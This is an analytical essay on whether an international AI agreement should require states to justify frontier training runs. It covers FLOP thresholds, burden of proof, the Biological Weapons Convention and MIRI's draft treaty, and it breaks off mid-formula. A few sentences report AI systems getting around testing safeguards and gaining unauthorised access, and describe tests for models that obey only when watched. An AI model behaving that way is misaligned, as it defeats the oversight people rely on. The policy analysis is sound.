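# Whether an International AI Agreement Should Require States to Justify Frontier Training

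## What it would mean for a state to justify a training run

Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would place a duty of affirmative justification on governments. A state that wanted to train a very large AI model, or to let a company on its territory train one, would have to give reasons and evidence for doing so, and the training could not go ahead if these were inadequate. Under the more familiar kind of rule, states may train what they like until someone shows that they have broken a limit. No agreement in force requires affirmative justification for training. The idea comes from a clause in the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which is only partly suited to AI.

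### Training runs and FLOP thresholds

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine what output the model gives for an input. The computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with the next batch. Training also includes later rounds of fine-tuning, which adapts the model with a smaller and more specific set of data, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts it according to the scores its own attempts receive. Frontier training means runs large enough to produce models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

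The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of just under 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used in training. One H100 running at that speed would need about 320 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand would need twelve days, or about a month at 40 percent of rated speed, which is closer to what large runs achieve.

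Proposed rules apply to large runs for practical reasons. A developer can calculate a planned run's FLOP before training, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities, and ability has broadly risen with the amount of computation used. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A high threshold exempts universities and ordinary firms.

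The number of operations is still only a proxy for danger. Better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a threshold that covers frontier training one year may miss it a few years later. The wording of the rule also matters. If it counts only the first and longest round of training, a state can do the rest unreported. If it does not specify how to count low-precision arithmetic, in which a chip performs more but less precise operations per second, each state will choose the method that suits it.

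### Five duties, from notice to approval

A requirement to "justify" a training run can be weak or strong. A proposal could contain any of the following duties for states, and each duty includes those above it.

1. **Notify.** The state tells the other parties that a run above the threshold is planned or under way.
2. **Declare details.** It adds the site, the developer, the number and type of chips, the dates and the expected FLOP.
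3. **State a purpose.** It says what the model is for.
4. **Defend the purpose with evidence.** It supplies material that could persuade a sceptic, such as a description of the training data, test plans or access for inspectors, and it must stop the run if the material does not persuade.
5. **Await approval.** It may not start until someone else has agreed.

When a state gives notice of a training run and describes its details, it reports facts, some of which a rival can check against satellite pictures or chip sales. A duty to state the run's purpose is easier to meet, because a government can write "scientific research" on a form whatever it is doing. Affirmative justification in the proper sense begins when the state must defend the run, because only then can its answer fail. Approval in advance differs from a defence mainly in timing, but the timing is important because once a run has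 finished, the model exists and anyone who holds its parameters can copy them in an afternoon. If a defence fails in the tenth week of a twelve-week run, only two weeks remain to stop it.

It also matters which claim a state would be defending. A government that declares a run to train a model for drug design might be claiming that the purpose is permitted, that the run is safe, or that it has declared everything it is doing. These claims require different evidence, but people who argue about justification often switch between them.

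A state can show what a training run is for by disclosing the training data, the tasks on which the developer scores the model, and the plans for its use, but this evidence doesn't establish that the model is safe. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of Finland in September 2026, 22 national and European leaders noted that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Such behaviour is dangerous whatever the developer wanted the system for. A government that claims a model is safe therefore has to show test results, containment and the means to shut the model down. It could present these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

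The claim that nothing undeclared is going on concerns every chip in the country that the drug-design run does not use. A government could prove its declared run harmless and still be using a second data centre for something else. To support this claim, it would need compute accounting, which means showing how it has used its known stock of chips and that the capacity left over is too small for a forbidden run.

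### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to meet it.

Suppose a state declares a training run for materials research under an agreement that forbids training models to attack computer networks. Reviewers find chemistry papers and a large amount of computer code in the training data. The code would help the model run simulations, but also break into networks. After asking questions and making a visit, the reviewers estimate a 70 percent chance that the purpose is permitted, and they cannot resolve the remaining doubt.

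Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that a training run has a permitted purpose and 30 percent likely that it violates the agreement. If the standard of proof is 90 percent, the outcome depends on who carries the burden. The run continues if the challenger must prove a violation, but stops if the state must prove a permitted purpose, because neither can reach 90 percent. If the standard is "more likely than not", the run continues whoever carries the burden, because the state can meet that standard and the challenger cannot.

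In general, if the standard of proof is a probability *s* of at least one half, who bears the burden decides the outcome when the chance of a permitted purpose lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. At a standard of 90 percent, that range runs from 10 to 90 percent, while at a bare majority it covers little more than a tie. Reviewers will seldom agree on a figure, and states would argue over the wording of the standard rather than the number. Still, the arithmetic shows that the effect of putting the burden on the state that trains depends on the standard. Moving the burden would change few outcomes if that state had only to show that a permitted purpose was more likely than not, but with a high standard it would stop every run about which reviewers stayed in real doubt.

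### The clause in the Biological Weapons Convention

The word "justification" comes from Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972). Each party agrees never to make, stockpile, obtain or keep biological agents or toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as vaccines do.) The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The treaty entered into force in March 1975, and UNODA, the UN disarmament office, counts 189 states parties.

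Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention is a purpose-based prohibition, which bans activities according to what they are for instead of listing forbidden items. A list would have worked badly because the same anthrax bacterium can be used to test a vaccine or make a bomb, so listing it would have shut vaccine laboratories and omitting it would have allowed the weapon. Under Article I, a laboratory may keep a few vials to test a vaccine, but it may not keep barrels of the same strain unless that quantity has a peaceful use. The clause also applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers agents made with techniques invented after 1972.

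The wording understandably appeals to people who think about AI. A large model lends itself to both good and harmful uses at least as much as a bacterium does, and a test of purpose does not go out of date as a FLOP threshold does. Even the phrase about types and quantities applies naturally to AI. A government that claimed to need 10^27 FLOP for a translation tool would have to justify the amount of compute as well as the purpose.

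The convention has no procedure for giving a justification. None of its fifteen articles obliges a state to tell anyone which agents it holds, let alone defend them, so it does not impose even notification, one of the five duties above. It also has no body to decide whether a given stock is justified and no system of verification. Under Article V, the parties consult one another about problems. Article VI lets a party that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate, and the parties undertake to cooperate with any investigation. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", so in practice the other parties have to find out which agents a state holds without justification and bring the evidence themselves.

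Article I contains a criterion but no procedure, so anyone who cites it as a precedent for affirmative justification has to supply the procedure from another source.

Article I forbids only what has "no justification", which gives the criterion a weakness of its own. Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, argues that on the ordinary meaning of those words, a state can plead that its acquisition of a suspect material has some justification, "however minor", and so falls outside the ban. She relies on the general rule of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a treaty to be read in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose.

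The argument is strong as a reading of the two words but weaker as a reading of the whole clause. Quantities must also have a justification, and a minor use justifies only a minor amount. The same rule of interpretation requires good faith and attention to the treaty's purpose, and both count against a pretext. Raxter also examines how states regulate the safety and security of their laboratories, argues that the meaning of Article I has evolved with that practice, and recommends changes to enforcement to match. Still, someone has to judge whether a justification is a pretext, and the convention assigns nobody to do it.

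The loophole would be wider for AI. Probably every frontier model could also tutor students, write software or help in a laboratory, so a ban on runs with no peaceful justification would prohibit almost none. The quantity test would help less than it does with anthrax, because almost any amount of computation can improve a general-purpose model. A workable clause would have to require a justification good enough for the size and risk of the particular run. That again raises the question of the standard of proof, which Article I does not specify.

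### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments produced several statements on advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. None of them requires a state to justify training.

The broadest proposal came from the United Nations. On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) says his proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's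 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A duty to justify training runs could fit under several of these headings, but he did not propose one, and he leaves office at the end of December.

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have so far agreed mainly to talk. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they set up an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention training runs. In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military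 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule covers the use of AI rather than its training, and a week later neither side had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed. Its text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names nine heads of state or government and nine companies as signatories, among them France, the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later French President Emmanuel Macron put the count at 18 leaders of states and governments and 11 from the AI industry. Neither the United States nor China is on the published list. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to be able to shut a model down even during training, and to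 support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). More important for the question of justification, these promises are made by companies, under the oversight of "competent national authorities", and no government undertakes to account to another for a training run on its own soil.

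The September call by the 22 leaders comes closest. It asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The United States and China were not among its first signatories either. Because developers measure capability on a model that already exists, states might meet only after the training run that was supposed to be justified beforehand.

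## The case for making states justify large runs before they start

If the finished model is itself the danger, states that meet only after it crosses a capability threshold are meeting too late. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls it "a dangerous road" to develop systems and only then decide whether they are deeply unsafe. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives practical reasons for deciding earlier. A company that has spent a fortune on a system will press to use it. Someone may also steal or leak the system, and once the capability has spread, governments will find it very hard to withdraw it.

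*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) also argues that controls before training would be less intrusive than controls afterwards. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI much more able than people at every intellectual task. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to police the use of models as well as their training, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

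Irreversible harm is a reason to ask questions before the run. Supporters of affirmative justification have a separate reason for putting the burden of proof on the side that trains, which is that it has the evidence. The developer holds the code, the training data, the results of smaller trial runs and its own test reports, and the government of the country where it operates can demand them. A rival government may have little more than satellite pictures and records of chip sales. If it must prove danger before it can see the developer's files, it may never see them.

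Placing the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a reason to test, because every test it skips weakens its own case. If outsiders must prove danger instead, a developer that runs few tests leaves them little evidence to find.

Even outsiders with good access may miss a danger. In 2023, as tests for dangerous abilities were becoming popular in AI policy proposals, some people working on them assumed that a model was safe unless testers found something wrong. Critics objected that this left a small team of auditors to find every danger. They wanted developers to present evidence of safety to a government body, as drug makers do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten found the same division when they reviewed treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Luca Righetti wants tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled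 trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued in 2023 that developers should instead have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

### The unequal costs of error

The argument for caution compares expected benefit with expected harm. Suppose a successful training run brings 10 units of benefit, a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, and *p* is the chance of catastrophe. The expected value of the run is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 10 − 1,010*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 10/1,010, about 1 percent. In general, if *B* is the benefit of success and *C* is the harm from catastrophe, the run is worth allowing only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*).

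With these figures, a state should have to show that its run has about a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. A standard of "more likely than not" would allow a run with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

Aguirre argues that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if humanity waits until it can build such systems safely, although he grants that slower medical progress is a real drawback. The option of waiting makes the limit stricter. Suppose that waiting loses 1 of the 10 units of benefit. Waiting is then worth 9 units, and going ahead now is better only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1/1,010, or about 0.1 percent.

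The same arithmetic shows why a clean test result may not be enough. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the tests catch 60 percent of models that would cause one and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent, still twice the limit of 1 percent.

In practice nobody can reliably estimate *p*, which is when the burden of proof matters most. Suppose reviewers can say only that the chance is between 0.1 and 5 percent. A challenger cannot show that it is above 1 percent, and the state that wants to train cannot show that it is below. If the challenger has the burden, the run goes ahead, with an expected loss of about 40 units if the true chance is 5 percent. If the state has the burden, the run stops, and the world gives up an expected gain of about 9 units if the true chance is 0.1 percent. A planner who wanted to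 avoid the worse mistake would put the burden on the state.

That result depends on the highest probability in the range. If reviewers could rule out any chance of catastrophe above about 1.9 percent, stopping the run would be a worse mistake than allowing it. The argument from unequal harms therefore supports requiring a justification only for runs where reviewers cannot rule out a substantial chance of catastrophe, not for every large computation.

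The ratio of 100 to 1 is also an assumption. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a few years will enter a larger benefit, while someone who thinks of human extinction will enter a harm so large that hardly any run could pass. Scher and colleagues, who take the second view, note that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI advances at around 10 percent, and call even that unacceptable. That figure is ten times the limit in the example, but it covers all AI development. Spread evenly over fifty runs, it comes to about 0.2 percent each, and every run would pass. Scher and colleagues would reply that the danger isn't spread evenly, and that the field can't reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities.

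A state that refrains may not prevent a catastrophe, because a rival may cause it instead. Suppose a careless rival would carry on if one country stopped, with a 5 percent chance of the same catastrophe, and the country could prevent this by training first. Refusing the run would then bring an expected loss of 50 units, and the acceptable risk of going ahead would rise from 1 percent to about 6 percent. This is a serious objection to placing the burden on one cautious company or country. The objection is weaker if an agreement also binds the rival, so the argument from unequal losses is stronger for an international rule than for a national one, provided the rival complies.

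### From companies to states

Most of the work on this idea concerns companies and their national regulators. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to show a regulator that they are keeping particular risks below limits the regulator sets. The paper uses "affirmative safety" to mean positive evidence that a risk is acceptably low, not just a lack of evidence that it is high.

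Wasil and colleagues model their proposal on the regulation of dangerous industries. In the United States, a reactor's designer must show that the core can be expected to suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI they suggest, purely as illustrations, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of human control or for biological weapons made with AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. By the formula above, 1 in 100,000 is the right limit if a catastrophe would do about 100,000 times as much harm as success would do good. The reactor standard is an annual rate, but they give no period for their AI limits, so a regulator would have to decide whether the limit applied to each model, to each year or to the whole life of a company.

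The evidence could come from tests of a model's behaviour, studies of its internal workings and mathematical guarantees about the training method. In a behavioural test, a novice might train the model on a task, and an expert would then check whether it learned to do the task properly or merely to please the novice. For studies of internal workings, a regulator might give developers a set of models that behave identically in the tests and ask them to pick out the ones that obey instructions only when watched. Wasil and colleagues would add evidence about the company itself, such as its protection against theft, its attitude to safety and its emergency plans.

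Much of this evidence did not exist when they wrote. They acknowledged that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and there were few formal guarantees for frontier systems. Their proposal specifies what a regulator should want to know but leaves much of the method for finding out to future research.

Aguirre takes the idea part of the way to the international level. He would require developers to hold licences, in tiers based on their systems' capabilities. Developers in the lowest tier would only notify the regulator, while those in the highest would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before development began. He suggests that international agencies might eventually review these safety cases, but developers would still have to make them. He mainly wants states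 to agree on a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model, starting at 10^27 FLOP. He reasons that rules between rivals must be as unambiguous as possible, and that national institutions can handle cases that need judgement.

OpenAI, one of the leading developers, now accepts part of the principle. In late November 2026, it proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far systems may exceed human abilities, and that they show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal does not specify where the limits would lie or how a company would pass the first check, and it concerns companies' obligations to one another.

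A duty on states is harder to operate than a duty on companies. A national regulator can demand documents and close a site, and it usually has no competing model. No authority has such powers over the United States or China, and the officials who know enough to review an American run may well work for a rival. A government may also be the customer for the model it is defending. The argument that the trainer holds the evidence still applies between states, perhaps with more force, because secrecy means outsiders know even less. But the regulatory precedents come from domestic regulation, where the reviewer can compel an answer.

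### Article IV of the MIRI draft treaty

MIRI has gone furthest in turning the idea into treaty language. An early version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, and Article IV would make each state answerable to the agency for all large training runs on its territory, including private ones.

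States and their companies could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to perform that many operations, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed this limit by accident.

Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run to the agency before it begins. The procedure has four steps:

1. The state hands over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. It gives the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data, under rules against copying and disclosure.
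2. The agency reviews the material and may ask for any further documents. It can refuse the run if the state gives it too little access to the data. It also agrees in advance on small changes that the developer may make along the way.
3. If the agency has not responded after 30 days, its silence counts as approval. It can extend the period by giving notice that it needs more time, and it may do so repeatedly, though the state can appeal against excessive delay.
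4. During the run, the agency may ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe.

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. It treats any new training of a model older than the treaty as post-training, because otherwise a state could keep improving one of today's large models. To prevent disputes over low-precision arithmetic, the draft counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

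The agency could authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology if two thirds of its council agreed. An exception could allow a run larger than 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for a smaller one.

This procedure puts the burden of producing evidence on the state, but the 30-day rule favours the state if the agency is slow or short of staff. The agency can reverse that advantage by sending a short notice of extension, without having to show any danger. Article IV also lists what the agency must see but sets no standard for how sure it must be before it lets a run proceed.

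The draft is much firmer about runs that break the rules. Under its Article II, unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a state caught with an undeclared run could not defend itself by saying the model was for weather forecasts. The biological weapons treaty contains no such presumption.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a revised text under which silence no longer counts as approval. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be present at the training site and give written approval before the run starts. Either may refuse or require changes, and the text doesn't limit their grounds for doing so. They must also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. If the evidence is inconclusive, the run does not start unless both inspectors choose to allow it, so the burden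 of proof falls on the state that wants to train. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still requires both approvals.

Neither version requires the state to say what the model is for. The review relies on the code, the data and the size of the run, which inspectors can examine directly, whereas they would have to infer a purpose. They can also check an algorithm against the list of approved techniques without knowing why the developer wants it. Of the five duties set out earlier, the MIRI draft requires approval in advance but does not require the statement of purpose.

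The exceptions make a model's purpose matter again. A state that wants to train a medical model above the ban line has to persuade the agency that the model is medical technology and that the activity is safe. This resembles the test in the biological weapons treaty, but adds a procedure, which that treaty lacks. It also has the same difficulty with dual use, since a model that designs proteins for medicines may help to design toxins. Article IV sets no upper limit on the size of an exempted run, so a broad reading of "medical technology" could allow a very large model.

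### How the thresholds compare with frontier models

These limits are far below the compute now used to train frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the MIRI draft's threshold for banning training and 50,000 times its threshold for reporting. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the flagship models of late 2026 have probably used more.

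The ban would also cover models well behind the frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A run at the ban line would cost about a million dollars. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that line by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train successors of the same size.

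The draft therefore applies its justification procedure only to medium-sized runs. It prohibits frontier training unless one of the exceptions applies. Using Article IV as a model for making states justify frontier runs would require raising its middle band by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

MIRI says it set the limits low because nobody knows how many operations it would take to produce a dangerous model. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison is persuasive to someone who already believes that the cliff exists and that braking does little harm, but critics dispute both points. MIRI describes its choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

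Better training methods make the gamble riskier over time. The institute cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and says more recent data suggest a faster decline. At the threefold rate, in a little under six years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the ability that requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

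A low reporting threshold also creates a lot of work. According to MIRI, a well-funded university laboratory owns about sixteen H100s. Running them at full speed, one such laboratory could produce a reportable run every week. Reviewers would have less time for each run, although they would see early whether small models were becoming more capable.

### A conditional treaty and national pre-approval

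Other proposals would keep frontier training legal but subject it to scrutiny. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and evaluate every model above it at intervals during development. The treaty would cover both civilian and military models, with no exemption for an international laboratory. The institutes could require safety cases, and if they decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that the model's development paused.

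The wording of this proposal leaves unclear who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But work pauses only when the institutes determine that the risk *is* unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. The proposal does not settle whether work continues if the institutes are neither convinced that the model is safe nor able to establish that it is dangerous. One more sentence in the treaty could settle this, but states would probably fight over it harder than over the rest of the text.

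The treaty also has checks throughout development, so it doesn't depend on a single decision before training starts. Reviewers would examine a real model, which is better evidence than a plan. But the model might acquire a dangerous ability between two evaluations.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that national governments gradually introduce a duty to justify frontier runs. Companies would first notify their government of planned runs. As systems became more capable, regulators would ask for a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case. Eventually, regulators might require their own prior approval, as they do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Belfield says a run should not go ahead if the regulator is not satisfied that the risks are low enough.

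The threshold would start at 10^26 FLOP, and Belfield expects it to rise. He argues that only a few companies can carry out runs that large, and that they do so once or twice a year, so the regulator would have few cases and could examine each closely. He adds that companies already plan these runs at length and assess the risks for themselves, so sharing the assessment would add little to their costs.

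In Belfield's scheme, states would answer to one another only indirectly. An international agency would harmonise national rules and monitor whether governments applied them, and states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. A government would have to show that its regulator was doing its job, and would not have to defend each run to foreigners. Governments may find this easier to accept, but it offers little protection against a government that controls its regulator and wants a dangerous model for itself.

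The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Proposal | Who makes the case, and to whom | Runs covered | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Company to national regulator | High-risk systems, with no FLOP figure | The developer has not met its burden |
| Aguirre | Company to regulator, perhaps with international review | Tiers by ability, under a cap of 10^27 FLOP | No licence in the upper tiers |
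| Belfield | Company to national regulator; state shows an agency that its rules work | Above 10^26 FLOP at first | The run does not start, once pre-approval is in force |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developer to safety institutes; states enforce a pause | Above a line that the institutes set | Unsettled |
| *Article IV*, web draft | State to international agency | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; ban above, with exceptions | The agency can extend its review, but silence permits the run |
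| Scher and colleagues | State to US and Chinese inspectors | The same bands | The run needs both signatures |

### Is the duty a ban in disguise?

When people began demanding in 2023 that developers prove their models safe, critics replied that this amounted to a ban on AI development. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe, or even what such a proof would look like, so a regulator who applied the rule literally would have to refuse every developer. Critics also doubted that a looser rule would improve safety much. It might require enormous files that only companies with large legal departments could produce, or accept proofs of something narrow and easy to check that had little to do with catastrophe.

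The objection is even stronger when the proof must come before training. A drug company can give a new medicine to a few volunteers before it treats thousands. The nearest equivalent in AI is a smaller training run, and developers use small runs to forecast large ones. But as MIRI explains, these forecasts predict a statistical score for how well the model will fit its data, and nobody has a dependable way to translate that score into real abilities. They also depend on the methods and data quality staying the same.

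Many supporters answer that they want evidence, and that "proof" was an unfortunate word. Reactor builders show that an accident is rare enough, not that it is impossible. Wasil and colleagues ask for risks below a stated limit. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil accept that developers cannot currently show how their systems reach conclusions, and suggest broader risk assessments instead. On this reading, a run can pass, so the duty to justify it is not a ban.

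How much this reply achieves depends on the standard of proof. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 trials, a developer would need about 300,000 independent, realistic trials without a failure. Nobody can run realistic trials of a world catastrophe, so most of the case would have to rest on reasoning about how the model works, where the evidence is weakest. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI safety institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A regulator could ask for less, for example that the company had searched hard for dangers and found none. But some supporters put the burden on the trainer because wrongly allowing a run could do far more harm than wrongly blocking one. That difference in harm also implies a standard of 99 percent or higher, so they cannot easily accept less.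 If they lower the standard enough for today's frontier runs to pass, they give up much of their reason for shifting the burden.

Aguirre's tiers partly answer this objection. Weak or narrow systems would need only a light justification, while systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy would need guarantees. That requirement would in effect ban top-tier systems until the science improved, and Aguirre says nobody should build them before then. This leaves a narrower dispute about where the top tier should begin.

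Scher and colleagues openly defend a ban. They argue that regulators and international standards bodies know no better than companies how to make a superintelligence safe, so a licensing system would have no sound basis for its decisions. They want a halt that could last decades, and concede that it would forgo useful abilities, burden industry and give up the American lead. They also say the political will for it does not exist. Their plan is more candid than a requirement to "justify" runs, because governments would know what they were giving up when they signed. Under a justification requirement, they might discover only later that no justification was good enough.

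A halt would only postpone the question of justification. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving AI control problems, an established consensus that its methods work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Anyone who wanted to resume frontier training would have to show that the world had met such conditions, though Scher and colleagues leave the details of that test open to debate.

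## The case for fixed limits, or for explanations only on challenge

If states must justify training, somebody has to judge their justifications. Supporters of fixed limits want to avoid that task by having the parties agree on a limit they can count and forbid any training that exceeds it, whatever its purpose. Supporters of explanation on challenge would only reduce the task. States would declare every large run and explain only those that another party questioned.

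### Why leave purpose out?

The argument for ignoring purpose begins with what one state can learn about another. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, calls an agreement "verifiable in theory" if keeping or breaking it would produce evidence that could, in principle, reach the state that checks. The test uses an imaginary perfect instrument that reveals whether a state kept a rule and discloses nothing else. An agreement fails if even that instrument would have nothing to measure.

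A rule about where certain objects are passes this test, but a promise about intentions does not. Harack and colleagues grant that declarations of intent can help build and maintain norms, but they write that such declarations "are not verifiable claims", and their study leaves out agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions.

Suppose a government declares that a training run of 10^26 FLOP is for medical research. The chips, electricity, code and training data all leave traces, but a plan to use the finished model to look for new poisons may exist only in an official's mind. The government could also form that plan a year after training ends.

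This argument is strong against a duty merely to state a purpose, but weaker against a duty to defend that purpose with evidence, because a state can show its data and test plans. Harack and colleagues themselves discuss rules on such inputs, including a ban on data that could help people make biological weapons, or on reinforcement learning methods that produce systems able to plan far ahead. In a procedure they call "greenlighting", the hardware stays locked until verifiers have examined the run's data, algorithm and settings in a jointly checked facility and issued a licence. That amounts to approval in advance, without anyone asking what the model is for. A supporter of fixed limits can therefore accept a good deal of scrutiny before training and still object to a rule whose result depends on what the state intends to do afterwards.

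A rule that passes the test in theory may still be impossible to verify now. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify detailed rules about the computations in one another's data centres, but that five years of serious effort should make it possible. A FLOP limit would therefore depend on equipment that nobody has installed. Engineers can build that equipment, which they could not do for a rule that depended on detecting intentions.

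Fixed limits have a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers in the five largest navies without requiring governments to explain what the ships were for. Harack and colleagues note that naval agreements of that period needed no cooperative inspection, because governments thought it impossible to hide a naval build-up. But the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, and the navies competed in cruisers instead. A limit on AI could similarly shift competition to whatever it does not count.

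### Counting operations or chips

Most proposals count training FLOP, as the MIRI draft does. The total is the product of the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. Of these, the number of chips is the easiest for an outsider to estimate. A rival can use satellites to look for large data centres and power lines, but it needs access or special hardware to learn how long the chips were training one model.

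An agreement could limit only the number of chips. This would be simpler to check, but it would slow a training run without capping its total computation. Ten thousand H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in about ten months. A patient state could exceed almost any FLOP figure at a modest site, or split the run among several sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the harder case, in which developers will be able to split runs with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, the rule would have to cover small data centres as well.

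The parties could also regulate how the chips are connected. During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results. If each chip could exchange them quickly only with a fixed group of others, a run that needed many groups would proceed much more slowly. Research that Harack and colleagues cite suggests that restricting how hardware is arranged could make a forbidden run about a hundred times as expensive.

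Harack and colleagues call such measures blunt. Their great advantage is that inspectors can check the wiring without learning what the state is computing. But the wiring would also hamper permitted work, probably could not achieve a complete ban, and would be awkward to change when the threshold moved. A system that monitored the computations could stop forbidden runs without hampering permitted work, but it would expose more to the verifiers, so a state that wants to keep its secrets may prefer the blunter rule.

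### Limiting ability

Both counts measure the inputs to a model. A limit on ability would instead require measuring what the model can do, and in late 2026 two leading developers argued publicly about how to do that.

OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens, the model's loss is

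*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

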